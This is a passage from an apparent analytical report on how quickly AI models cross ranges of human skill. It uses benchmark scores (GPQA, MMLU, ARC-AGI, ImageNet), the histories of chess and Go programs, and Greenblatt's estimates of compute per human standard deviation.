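The last two columns apply the same rates to every test, although progress has varied between fields and between parts of the scale. The years show how long models would take at the recent pace, not how long they actually took.

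### When do models cross each range?

The Lab's four-axis model gives separate crossing dates for different kinds of skill. The Lab extends the recent trend in the best models until it reaches each human tier. These are the dates from the majority of its runs, as of the end of August 2026:

| Skill | Skilled Generalist | Higher tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | About now | Domain Expert by spring 2027, Top Performer by mid-2028 |
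| Agentic capabilities | About now | Committee of Domain Experts by mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Already passed | All already passed |

The forecasts don't show a clear difference in the width of the human range between fluid intelligence and agentic work. In fluid intelligence, the forecast time from the Skilled Generalist to the Domain Expert is about eight months. In agentic work, the forecast time from the Skilled Generalist to the Committee is about ten months. The Lab's rules place the Committee no lower than the Domain Expert, so reaching the Domain Expert in agentic work should take at most about ten months.

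They are also too uncertain to show a small difference. The 95% intervals span several years and are longer for agentic work, and the minority runs give different dates.

Some of the forecast gap may also come from the rule that experts can't be below generalists. In the earlier example on the single index, such a rule raised the estimated gap from zero to four points. At 14 points a year, that would add more than three months to a human range even if the two groups were equally capable.

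On the science axis, every model since 2023 is above all the human tiers. If that placement is right, models crossed the whole human range before the data begin, so the axis can't show how long that took.

Direct scores on GPQA give a different result. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 39% when the benchmark's creators tested it, slightly better than the non-experts' 34%. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model to beat the experts OpenAI had recruited, which suggests a crossing time of about a year and a half. The score comparison is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on how the four-axis model divides a score between skills.

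### Games and image recognition

Chess programs needed decades to cross the human range. In 1967, Mac Hack became the first program to play against people in tournaments, at the level of a weak club player. Thirty years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go programs played like weak amateurs in the mid-1990s and reached strong amateur level by about 2012. Four years later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

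AI seems to have crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. Researchers also tested two people on this task. One had practised on 500 pictures and was wrong 5.1% of the time, and the other had practised on 100 and was wrong 12% of the time. The best program of 2013 was slightly better than the less practised person, and by February 2015 a Microsoft system had overtaken the more practised one. Programs took less than a year and a half to cross the range between these two people.

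The contrast is partly due to the choice of people. The chess range runs from a weak club player to a world champion. The ImageNet range is between two people who had practised for different amounts of time and are only 0.9 logits apart, and nobody tested a beginner or a champion on ImageNet. Computing power and investment also grew at different rates in the two periods. These histories show that crossing times can differ enormously, but they don't show that people differ more in chess than in recognising pictures.

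### How many standard deviations does more compute buy?

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt tried to express the value of extra compute in human terms. Effective compute counts better methods as extra compute, so a new method that does as well as the old one would with ten times the compute raises effective compute tenfold.

Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI model up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession, and allows three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times as fast. In a profession of 2 million people with normally distributed ability, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. A model would therefore need about 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute (5 / 1.2) to go from the median to the best. Greenblatt estimates that effective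 compute grows about 15-fold a year, so this would take three and a half years.

Some of the evidence comes from exams that people also take. Effective compute grew by perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The table shows how much the models' results rose and how much more effective compute a gain of one human standard deviation would take at that rate.

| Exam | Gain in standard deviations | Orders of magnitude per standard deviation |
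|---|---|---|
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| SAT, reading and mathematics | 0.5 | 2 to 3 |

Measured in standard deviations of a crowd, every field's range has the same width by definition, so to compare fields we measure the standard deviation itself in compute. The same two models took all four exams, so any error in their compute cancels out when we compare exams. By this measure, people's scores are spread almost three times as widely on the SAT as on the verbal GRE.

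I wouldn't read that as a difference between subjects, though, because different people take each exam, and applicants to graduate school are probably more alike than school leavers. The results also come from only one pair of models, and the version of GPT-4 tested couldn't process images, which limited its scores on questions with pictures.

Greenblatt estimates that skill in Go rises by 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, based on a rough reading of how AlphaGo Zero improved during training. At that rate, going from the median player to the best would take only 1.3 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. But the estimate falls to about 1 standard deviation if the program can't search through possible moves during a game, which would at least double the range.

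Redwood Research also offers a version based on rank, in which a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model's rank 20-fold. The two versions differ most near the top. Going from the 1,000th best person in a profession of 2 million to the best takes 2.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute in the rank version, but 1.3 in the version based on standard deviations. Greenblatt expects the rank version to be more accurate around the level of top humans, because AI has historically taken longer to get through that part of the range than the standard deviation version predicts.

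Neither version fits the general scale well. The 5.1 orders of magnitude between the Average Human and the Domain Expert would equal about 6 standard deviations, a level that only one person in a billion reaches. The shorter estimate of 4 orders of magnitude would still make the Domain Expert about one in a million, and people with PhDs are far more common than that. The Lab's distance may be too long, or years of study may separate specialists from other people by more than a normal distribution of ability would suggest. Greenblatt describes the estimate as speculative, with huge error bars, so it can't settle the question.

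### Which differences between fields hold up?

The human range is wider for academic knowledge (MMLU) than for visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) under most changes to the calculation. The central estimate for MMLU is 35 index points, compared with 13 for ARC-AGI. The weakest input for MMLU is the position of LLaMA-7B, which Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 86 to 103. Across that interval, the MMLU range varies from 27 to 47 points. If experts had scored 80% instead of the estimated 89.8%, the central estimate would fall to 27 points. The ARC-AGI range would reach 27 points only if the graduates had scored 99.9% instead of 98%.

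Models also took longer to cross the human range on MMLU than on ARC-AGI. GPT-4 was far above the crowd workers' MMLU position in March 2023, and the best models reached the experts' position in June 2024, so the crossing took more than 15 months. On ARC-AGI, the index puts the two human groups at 151 and 164. According to Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro passed the lower level in November 2025, with a score of 153. Claude Fable 5 was just below the higher level in June 2026, at 162, but the scores Mantell and Stewart reported in October put two models at 169. The ARC-AGI crossing therefore took less than a year.

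It is less certain which range is wider when they are measured in compute. The two ranges are on different parts of the index, and results from the Llama models suggest that each point takes more compute higher up. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 to 15 points around the MMLU range but only 5 around the ARC-AGI range, both ranges are between 2 and 3 orders of magnitude wide.

Chemistry has a wider range than biology unless its questions have a slope more than 2.1 times as steep as biology's. That seems unlikely for two sets of questions in the same format from the same benchmark, but it isn't impossible, since Epoch's two example slopes differ by a factor of 2.6. Evaluators could check this without testing more people by comparing how quickly models' scores rise on the two sets of questions.

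The human range in mathematics can't be ranked against the ranges in biology and chemistry. Depending on the assumed slope, the range on MATH could be narrower than biology's or wider than chemistry's. The MATH figure also compares two individuals, and neither they nor the OTIS students are comparable to the PhDs who took GPQA.

The measured range can depend more on who takes the test than on the field. Crowd workers and experts are 3.8 logits apart on MMLU, while biologists and PhDs in other fields are 1.4 logits apart on GPQA's biology questions. The range in biology may look narrower only because no crowd workers answered those questions. If crowd workers had scored 27%, slightly above guessing, the range would also be 3.8 logits.
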